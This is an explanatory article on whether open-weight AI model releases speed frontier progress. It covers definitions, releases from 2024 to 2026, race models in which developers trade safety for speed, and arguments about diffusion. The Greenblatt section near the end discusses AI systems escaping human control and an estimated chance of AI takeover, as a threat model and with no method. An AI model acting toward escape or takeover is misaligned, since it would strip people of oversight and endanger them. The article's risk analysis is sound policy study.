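# Open-weight AI releases and the speed of frontier progress

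## What an open-weight release is, and what it would mean to speed the frontier

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and several Chinese companies have all made such releases since 2024, and the strongest of these models now compete with models that other companies only sell access to. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether these releases make the most advanced AI arrive sooner.

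### Open and closed models

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and predicts what text should come next. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, called the architecture. Training then sets the numbers inside it, called the weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions improve. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, also distinguishes the architecture from the weights that training produces, and describes the two as together turning an input into an output.

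Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model takes a rack of expensive chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the smaller of the company's two open models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

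An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT series, stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers send it requests over the internet through an API. The developer of a closed model can raise the price, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that has released the weights has none of these powers over people who run their own copies. Those people can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release.

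Most weights come with a licence. Some licences allow nearly everything, while others set conditions. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue, according to *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture by a researcher who helped build the open model family OLMo (Lambert, 2026). Lambert notes that courts have tested few such terms, so it is unclear how binding they are.

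### The frontier and what moves it

The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached. Outsiders usually see only the public frontier, the best model they can use, because a developer may keep a stronger one in-house for months. The frontier also varies by task, so a claim that someone has "reached the frontier" needs to specify the task. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with its Ergo model, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every listed closed model on DeepSWE, a coding test, but gets about half the score of the best closed model on a test of scientific computing tasks.

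The frontier advances mainly through more compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and try out ideas. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, according to an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited by Inside Privacy. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more capability out of the same compute.

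A model built with a method called mixture of experts splits each layer into many blocks and uses only a few of them for each word, so it can store a lot while needing little computation to run. OpenAI's larger open model has 128 blocks per layer and uses four at a time, so only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights are active for any one word.

Better methods also apply after the first long phase of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that gains increasingly come from this later stage, called post-training, and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, though bigger initial runs still help. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts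 tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The extra training raised its score on the company's in-house test of long coding jobs from 55.95% to 61.2%, three months after K3 came out. Anyone else could have started from the same K3 weights in that time, but they would have lacked Moonshot's compute and the practice tasks it had built across hundreds of fields.

Speeding the frontier means bringing forward the date when the best model anywhere reaches a given level of capability. For that to happen, either the leading developer must get there sooner, through more compute, better methods or less time spent on checks, or another developer must overtake it.

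### Weights, papers, code and data

People often call all of these releases "open source", but they differ in ways that matter a good deal for the speed of frontier progress. A developer can publish its weights, a paper on its methods, its code and its training data separately, and usually publishes only some of them. OECD's *AI openness* therefore treats openness as a spectrum.

Anyone who has a model's weights can use and extend its abilities without paying for the training, but the weights don't include an account of how the developer produced them. A company whose own model is already better has little use for them as a product. A paper, by contrast, describes a method, which is worth most to whoever has the compute to apply it at scale, and that may well be the leader. But closed labs can also publish papers, and open-weight developers can choose not to, so if a leading lab picks up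 an idea from a rival's paper, the rival's decision to release its weights may have had nothing to do with it.

Released code saves other developers engineering time. Moonshot released three pieces of its training infrastructure alongside the Kimi K3 weights and a detailed technical report, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Developers withhold data more often than any other component. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model with a technical report in January 2025, yet Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data. DeepSeek says little about the text used to train R1's underlying model beyond "plain web pages and e-books".

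*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the data and the training code. The Open Source Initiative therefore calls a system open source only if its developer releases the weights, the full training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models come near this standard. Lambert counts Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi as open weights, and only research projects such as OLMo and Pythia as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data, sit in between.

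OpenAI's gpt-oss models show that a developer can release a model's weights while revealing little about how it trained the model. OpenAI used techniques informed by its most advanced internal systems, but its announcement describes post-training in only a few lines, as a process similar to the one for o4-mini, with a stage of supervised examples and a stage of heavy reinforcement learning.

### Seven releases, 2024 to 2026

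- July 2024: Llama 3.1, from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The largest version has 405 billion parameters.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek (2025) put it level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, code and reasoning, and its licence lets others train their own models on R1's outputs, a practice called distillation.
- July 2025: Kimi K2, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. The licence asks only that very large commercial users display the model's name.
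- 5 August 2025: gpt-oss, in two sizes, from OpenAI. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and the larger one came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller models, on its core reasoning tests.
- 27 July 2026: Kimi K3, also from Moonshot. The company had unveiled it on 16 July, when Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available.
- Early November 2026: Kimi K3.1 Pro, again from Moonshot, which had sold access to it since 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights followed.
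- 1 December 2026: Ergo, from Amazon, which ranks it first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests it reported.

### Why developers give weights away

Training is expensive. OpenAI called gpt-oss "the result of billions of dollars of research" (quoted in Goldman, 2025), but let people download it for free. Some of the reasons for giving a model away are matters of principle. Lambert lists scientific progress, the wish to prevent a few people from controlling a powerful technology, and the free software movement's older conviction that users should control their own computing.

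The commercial reasons depend on what a company sells. A company that sells something people buy alongside AI models gains when the models become cheap, and Lambert names Meta among the supporters of openness on these grounds. This price effect is called commoditization, meaning that a capability earns less once many suppliers offer it. Amazon says customers want control over the models they use, and it also sells those customers computing. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ergo can be downloaded or used through Amazon's cloud service, and that its fastest version runs on Amazon's own chips.

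Moonshot, by contrast, does sell access to its models. But three days after unveiling Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open weights let other firms serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away, and the licence gives Moonshot a claim on the bigger of those firms. OpenAI presents gpt-oss as a complement to its paid service and as a way to spread American-made AI to places that cannot afford that service or adapt it to their needs.

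These differences affect how long the practice can last. A cloud company can keep releasing models that earn nothing directly, but a startup that depends on model sales still has to find money for its next training run.

### Three effects that are easy to run together

An open-weight release can have three different effects. It can make the frontier move faster, which is measured by the date on which the best model reaches a given level of capability. It can bring more developers close to the frontier, which is measured by the number of developers within some distance of the leader. And it can let more people use existing models, which is measured by the number of people who can afford to run or adapt a capable one. News coverage tends to treat these effects as one thing, using phrases such as "the gap is closing" or "AI is accelerating".

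An invented example shows the difference between them. Suppose that in January the leading company has a model that scores 80 on a broad test, and the company is on course to reach 90 the following January. Four other developers' models score between 50 and 60. In June, one of the four releases the weights of a new model that scores 72. Two of the other three drop their own models, train the new one further, and score 74 by September. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company installs the model on its own machines, and a few thousand programmers start using it for a fraction of what they used to pay. The leading company finds nothing it needs in the 72-point model and reaches 90 in January as planned.

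In September, three developers are within eight points of the leader's model, whereas in January the nearest was at least 20 points behind. Access has widened a great deal, but the frontier is exactly where it would have been without the release.

An open-weight release can also widen access without speeding frontier progress. After gpt-oss came out in August 2025, anyone with a single 80-gigabyte chip could run a model about as good as o4-mini, but the release brought developers that already had something better no closer to the frontier.

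### Compared with what?

We know the leader's date in the example only because the example is made up. In real cases, nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, and a breakthrough that follows an open release might have happened anyway. The OECD recommends judging the risk of sharing a model's weights by how much risk it adds compared with keeping the same model closed, an approach called marginal analysis. The same comparison can be applied to the effect of a release on speed.

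Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the baseline matters. Moonshot sold it for nearly two weeks with its weights still private. On launch day, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recorded that the model scored above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at half the price of Opus. Any pressure this put on American companies came from a strong, cheap competitor, and a closed model could have applied it too. The effects of competition and openness are hard to separate fully, though, because Moonshot had announced the release date for the weights and everyone could plan around it. Without its tradition of openness, Moonshot might also have attracted fewer users and less money, and never trained the model at all.

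Judging releases one at a time can also hide their combined effect on speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro may add little to a world that already has Kimi K3, and K3 little to a world that has its predecessors, while the whole series adds a lot to a world with no open models. The OECD warns that tolerance for harm can rise unnoticed in the same way if each new model is compared with an ever more permissive baseline.

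The three main views differ on how open releases would affect the invented leader's January date. One is that they speed the frontier and move the date up to autumn, because published methods and a shared starting point help more people find improvements, and because a leader with rivals close behind hurries or takes less care, a pressure known as race dynamics. Another is that they mainly spread what exists and leave the date unchanged, since the leader is already past anything the release contains. The third is that they slow the frontier and push the date back to spring or later, because customers who can get 72 points almost free pay less for 80, which leaves the leader less to spend on reaching 90.

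## The case that open releases speed the frontier and tighten the race

The view that open releases would move the invented leader's date from January to autumn combines several mechanisms. As an argument it has four premises:

1. Other developers can build on released weights instead of paying to train an equivalent model, so more of them get close to the leader.
2. The methods behind a release spread with it, through papers, code and study of the model itself, and the leader can use them too.
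3. Once people can download a capability for nothing, no company can charge much for it, so a leader that wants revenue has to move on to something newer.
4. Companies and governments that see a rival close behind spend more, release sooner or check less.

By themselves, open-weight releases only bring followers closer to the frontier, so someone can accept that they help followers a great deal and still deny that they speed up frontier progress.

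Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the decision to release. A team that opens its model gains from outside contributors and a better reputation, while each rival gains from access to the model. The team cares about its position relative to its best rival, so it opens the model only if its own gain is larger than the resulting improvement in the best rival's position. Trailing teams have the most reason to release, because a weak model hardly helps the leaders. This fits the claim that open releases tighten the race better than the claim that they speed the frontier. However, the researchers assume the gains from sharing, so their analysis cannot show how large those gains are.

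### Bostrom on speed and closeness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom said he knew of no earlier academic work that directly addressed the question. He used "openness" mainly to mean the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and was not writing about weights in particular.

Bostrom expected openness to have little effect on the speed of AI progress. Publishing existing work spreads it faster, but so much was already public that he thought the extra effect would be small. Over a period long enough for new research, openness reduces duplicated effort but can also weaken the incentive to invest. He thought one lab's choice to be more open would plausibly speed progress a little, especially if the lab worked on theory or general methods. A rule or norm that pushed every developer towards openness could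 speed progress or slow it. Even a modest speed-up has a downside in his analysis, because it leaves less time to prepare. Safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would help them less than it would help everyone else.

Bostrom gave much more weight to how close competing developers are to one another. If they all have the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the best. He was mainly concerned with the last stretch before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ideas published long before then would have spread by that point anyway, so he thought early openness might do little harm, and that a lab could start open and close later. But a lab that keeps the right to close cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, which is one of the main reasons for wanting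 openness.

Bostrom's argument needs some adjustment for open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a frontier lab. Instead, he writes, people can use an open model but cannot improve on it. That is too strong, since a developer with enough compute can train released weights further, much as Moonshot did with its own Kimi K3. Bostrom had already named compute as one of the things that would still divide developers. A more defensible conclusion is that open weights bring developers closer to the frontier only if they can pay for large amounts of compute. Few can, but one close rival is enough to create the problem that worried Bostrom most.

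### Losing the option to wait

Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system in January, and its nearest rival is eight months behind. Making the system safe to use takes another six months, and that work can't start until the system exists. The leader stops improving the system, finishes the safety work in July, and still has two months before the rival finishes a comparable system in September.

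Now suppose an open release has helped the rival and cut the margin to three months, so the rival arrives in April. If the leader still waits until July, it spends three months behind a competitor that may have skipped safety work entirely. To keep its lead, it would have to do half its planned safety work or less.

An open release that lets developers skip six months of work can also bring the next frontier advance forward by up to six months, even without better methods or more chips. Development that would have resumed in July can continue in January instead.

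The same arithmetic applies to a safeguard that reduces performance. If it makes a system only as good as one from five months earlier, a developer with an eight-month lead can leave it on and stay three months ahead, but a developer with a three-month lead falls two months behind. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Researchers might find a safeguard that reduces performance less, but only a developer with a large lead can wait for that without falling behind.

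This depends on what the rival does in April. If it also stopped for six months, the leader could take its full six months and stay ahead. But Bostrom argues that the more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will continue without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

When there are few developers, a shared fear of disaster may be enough to slow the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and two equally advanced firms can keep each other to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels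 of risk, either outcome can be stable. So a close race does not always rule out a pause, at least between two firms that fear the same disaster and can see what the other is doing. On the argument set out above, however, open releases would produce more than two developers, a case outside this two-firm model.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study the pressure to skip precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

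A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. Against that, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and its AI is now less safe if it does, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

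s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves everyone's safety.

Teams may also know their own capability, or everyone's, and the paper has a formula for the chance of disaster in each case. The chances below are for μ = 2 and e = 1, which means that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

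| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in each row, but the paper finds one exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

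The bottom row, in which teams know everyone's capability, comes closest to a race between developers that can download and test each other's models. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To draw level, the runner-up must lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also its payoff if it then wins. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut its own safety to catch up. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, the chance is 70%.

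The model does not include openness, but it is fairly clear where open releases would fit in. Shared weights and methods can add teams, shorten leads and narrow the spread of capabilities, all of which the model associates with more danger, apart from the exception above. However, Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity, and less enmity always makes their race safer. Bostrom likewise thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits would have less reason to hurry. The net effect depends on whether a release does more to narrow the gap between rivals or to reduce their enmity. It probably does more to narrow the gap, because releasing one AI model does little to assure a competitor that it will share in the next one.

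In the Armstrong model, teams give up safety to win, but the model doesn't include how many months they gain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include the expected arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to a plain summary from the University of Chicago Harris School, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings the arrival date forward. Free weights may act much like extra resources if they spare developers some of the cost of training, and this is the clearest way for openness to speed up progress in these models.

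### What rivals know about each other

The claim that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous has not held up in general. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the Armstrong model by adding luck, so that the better team does not always win. The effect of that knowledge then depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory.

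In the model, competitors compete less when they learn that the capability gap between them is wide, but cut back on safety to get ahead when they learn that it is narrow. The danger from narrow gaps outweighs the benefit from wide ones only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. The Soviets also boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the facts secret, so American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the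 Soviet Union had four. These cases suggest that either a public demonstration or ignorance of a rival's progress can start a race, but they are only illustrations and cannot separate the effect of information from everything else that drove the Cold War.

An open release is more like Sputnik than the missile boasts, because outsiders can test the model themselves. Its effect depends on what they find. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude that a closer race can be safer. They compare it to runners near a finish line. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly and those far behind give up, so those slightly behind are the most tempted to take a shortcut. Letting a trailing country catch up reduces the shared risk if hostility is high and the country is fairly capable. It increases the risk if hostility is moderate or the country is too weak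 to win even by cutting corners. A release is therefore worse for safety when it gives a hopeless follower some chance of winning than when it brings a follower who already had a chance level with the leader.

A little experimental evidence suggests that falling behind in a race tempts people to take more risks with safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which earned one step of progress, and unsafe development, which earned one and a half steps and more immediate money but carried a growing chance of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. They also chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and this finding was more robust. The effect of position was statistically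 significant in only one of the two full analyses, and the experimenters looked for both patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed. The experiment was a game with small stakes, so it only makes the argument somewhat more psychologically plausible.

News alone can also make rivals speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that publishes proof of a dangerous capability so that others can defend against it. A competitor may infer that the lab has made progress and bring forward its next investment, as long as it still has a chance of catching up. If the lead looked unbeatable, the same news would discourage it. Ding also mentions that OpenAI started work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. If warnings and rumours are enough to speed up a rival, releasing the weights may give it little extra reason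 to hurry, though the weights would still add something to its abilities.

Published weights also don't show what a developer is building now. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to hold back together when each can hide its internal capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, both push the frontier further and the risk of disaster rises. A developer that releases an older model reveals that it is at least that capable, which might make its competitors hurry. But they still have to guess how much further it has got, so the release doesn't give them the oversight that might let them slow down.

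### Governments that return and developers that release early

In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata argued that open models, if anything, weaken the profit motive for racing. Replies offered two ways open models might still speed things up.

A government may conclude that its country is too far behind to catch up, and spend its money on protection from other countries' AI instead. If someone then releases a strong open model, the government's researchers can study it and get close to the frontier, making a national programme look worthwhile again.

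A company could change its mind in the same way, but the free model also reduces what the company would earn from success. A government that wants security more than sales has less reason to care about that. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this motive as a country's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that formula, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, whatever happens to the price of AI.

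The argument holds only if a government had given up, or had held back because it thought the race was lost. Tech Policy Press observes that DeepSeek showed China was less far behind than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had thought. A release could therefore change a government's estimate of its chances, but this example doesn't show that any government re-entered a race it had abandoned. A returning government would also bring the frontier forward only if it overtook the leader or frightened the leader into moving faster.

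The other reply is that even a developer that would prefer AI to progress slowly may want to have the best open model, for prestige or future customers. When another developer releases a better one, the first developer could bring its own next release forward, even if neither earns anything from the models. If it already had that model in-house, the earlier release moves only the public frontier. The frontier itself moves only if the developer also trains its next model sooner and is near the frontier.

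A commenter also questioned how quickly the profit motive would weaken, pointing out that founders of AI companies tend to be unusually confident of success. They may therefore keep racing to stay ahead long after falling prices have made it a poor investment.

### Many competitors and the fear of domination

Supporters of openness often reply that a close race is desirable because it stops any one company from dominating. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. But this argument is about who holds power and doesn't address the effect on speed. Someone who fears domination more than haste could accept all four premises and still want open releases.

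Bostrom doubts that a world with many AI systems would be easier to control. Systems built from the same published code could share a flaw and fail together. He also thinks openness could favour a small group if the last step to superintelligence requires a new idea rather than more chips, because a small team could then take that step by building on everyone else's published work.

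## The case that open releases mainly spread existing capabilities

On this view, the hypothetical leader reaches 90 in January regardless of what anyone else releases in June. The best open model is weaker than the best closed one, and a leader learns little from weights that are worse than its own. A release therefore gives more people a capability without changing when somebody first had it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument covers what a leader can learn from a rival's weights but not race pressure. A leader that learns nothing from the weights may still hurry when it sees how good they are.

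### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the argument a simple formal basis. They define a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f describes how well that money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms improve f over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

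Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls tenfold each year. The leader spends $1 billion, a smaller company $100 million and a university $1 million. The company can match the leader's present model after one year and the university after three, but by then the leader has used the same improvements to move further ahead. If the company releases its weights as soon as it has trained the model, the university gets that capability two years early, but the release doesn't change when the leader reaches any level of capability.

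That last part is true only because the example, like the model behind it, takes the improvements in f as given. Pilz and colleagues note that in reality, leading developers often discover better algorithms first and have become reluctant to publish them, which widens their lead. Raising their spending faster than everyone else has the same effect. Followers catch up when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending barely improved the leaders' results.

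This model describes well how capabilities spread, but it can't show that their spread has no effect on the frontier. In the model, a release never improves f, whereas the opposing side expects published methods to improve it.

### Lambert on perpetual catch-up

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated in February that open models were about six months behind the best closed models and that the gap was holding steady. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Although he is one of the best-known advocates of open models, he considers the talk that they are about to catch up, which a new open model sets off every four to six months, overblown. In his account, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and open models make each task cheap once they can do it.

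Lambert was surprised that the gap was so small. He and many others had expected the leading American labs to pull away because they have far more money, computing power and user data. One explanation he considers is that performance rises only with the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold advantage yields a modest improvement. He later added another in *Kimi K3*, a July post in his newsletter Interconnects: catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next approach. By then he had cut his estimate of the gap to between three and five months. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

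The diffusion argument would be refuted if open developers overtook the frontier, but not if they only shortened the lag, since a developer can stay one month behind indefinitely. Lambert thought Kimi K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes the lead outright, though he still expected American companies to make the best models. One reason he gave, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), is that reinforcement learning has made access to real work more valuable for training, and closed labs have millions of people using their tools on real jobs.

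If followers kept up purely by distilling closed models, their releases would contain little that the leaders didn't already have. In February, Lambert thought distillation explained much of the catching up but was becoming less relevant, because post-training now depends more on a model's own attempts at tasks than on a capable teacher model. By July he judged that distillation had contributed relatively little to Kimi K3, which makes the followers look stronger and weakens the claim that leaders have nothing to learn from them.

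Lambert expects open models to matter most for basic research and for the spread of AI around the world, both of which move more slowly than the frontier. When Llama was the best open model, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and he believes the results fed into later models. Researchers now use Alibaba's Qwen models in the same way. He also notes that the field is moving so fast that this research could influence frontier models much sooner than usual. His account fits the diffusion argument better than most, but it still allows for open weights to help the leading developer.

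### Weaker overall, but with something new

A model that is weaker on average can trail on most tests and still contain a better way of handling long documents. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as a single distance because this hides which capabilities each model covers. A release teaches the leader nothing only if the leader already has everything useful in it, which a higher score does not guarantee.

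Kimi K3 is a good test of this case. At launch it was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranking behind both on the Artificial Analysis index. But it used two new architectural components, one that changes how information moves along a long text and another that changes how it moves between layers. Moonshot said that these changes, together with better data and training recipes, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If that figure is right, K3's methods need about 40% of the compute to reach the same capability. A leading lab with ten times Moonshot's budget could have gained even more from such an improvement than Moonshot did, unless it already had something as good.

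It is less clear that releasing the weights made these ideas available. Interconnects traces the first component to Gated Delta Networks, a design from late 2024 that academics did much to develop. Moonshot then published its own version in a paper on a smaller model, and recent Qwen and Nemotron models adopted related designs. A closed lab could have read about the idea long before July 2026. K3 added evidence that the idea still worked in a very large model. That evidence is useful because testing an idea at that size is expensive, but it is less valuable than the idea itself.

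New ideas can also come from the people who use a model after its release. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, was not the best of its kind, but outsiders built many techniques on it. One of them, ControlNet, lets a user fix the layout of a picture with a sketch or a pose. Inspecting Stable Diffusion at release would not have revealed this technique. Open language models have led to fewer striking examples, and some of the work people did on them would probably have happened through paid access anyway.

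### Greenblatt's case for tolerating dangerous releases

In mid-2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considered open-weight models with the same level of capability. He thought releasing them would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but would probably still do more good than harm.

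Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt estimated that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%. He put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were worth that much.

Greenblatt's main consideration was the risk that far more capable AI systems would escape human control. He thought open weights would help reduce that risk because they let researchers outside the big companies retrain a model however they like, study a version that never refuses requests, and examine its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or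 1.6 billion of about 8 billion people. Cutting the risk by one part in 16,000 would therefore prevent 100,000 expected deaths, enough to offset a year of the harm he feared from open weights. The same reasoning gives a different answer for someone who thinks takeover is very unlikely, and Greenblatt acknowledges this for anyone who expects future risks to go well by default.

He argued that open releases could speed up progress by helping outsiders advance AI capabilities in general, which he considered probably bad. In a footnote he added, more speculatively, that they could slow progress by cutting the biggest companies' revenue. He clearly thought neither effect was large enough at that level of capability to decide the matter. Even so, he would not campaign for such releases, because the expected number of deaths was large and the benefit quite uncertain. He also didn't think people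 worried about takeover should campaign against them. Much of the benefit of open releases would disappear if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

Two of the exceptions he made concern the speed of the frontier. The first is a model that can substantially accelerate AI research. He suggested a threshold of making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, which would fit a year's improvements into eight months. Anyone with enough chips can use such a model's weights to look for new capabilities, so releasing them does more than spread an existing one. The leader might still gain nothing if its own model is better at research, but followers would gain a great deal. Whether any open model has reached this point is an empirical question.

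The second exception is a release that reveals important methods other leading developers don't yet know. Weights necessarily expose a model's architecture. Greenblatt suggests that researchers might also work out parts of the training, such as the mix of data, from the probabilities the model assigns to different texts. He didn't find this decisive in 2025 because most AI companies leak so badly. Lambert describes Silicon Valley researchers trading technical secrets with friends after work. If the leader can already learn a rival's method through such leaks, a release adds little, but keeping the weights private also does little to contain the method.

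A commenter objected that Greenblatt had overestimated how much large open models help safety research. The commenter found very little safety work using DeepSeek's full-size R1 and V3 models. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 or 32 billion parameters. A developer could therefore provide most of the research benefit by releasing its best small model, without releasing one near the frontier. Greenblatt replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and that he expected them to move to somewhat larger models, which could come close to the frontier.

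The objection seems right about 2025, and it applies to capabilities research too. If full-size weights are too unwieldy for most outside researchers, those researchers won't do much to speed up the frontier with them either, though large companies can handle models of that size. Weights may also help safety research more than capabilities research, because much safety research tests or examines a finished model, while capabilities research is mostly about how to train the next one.

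### The lag as time to prepare

If open models always trail, the delay gives everyone else some warning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point in a July 2024 thread, included in LessWrong's *Open Source AI* collection. Ideally, he wrote, open models would lag a year or two behind the frontier, so that the world could assess and prepare for big risks before everyone had access. He thought they already did, and so expected closed models to matter more. If open models caught up, he favoured a compulsory, fixed waiting period in which defenders could use a new model before its weights were released. The lag is now only a few months, shorter than Ngo wanted, so anyone who shares his view has to consider the waiting period.

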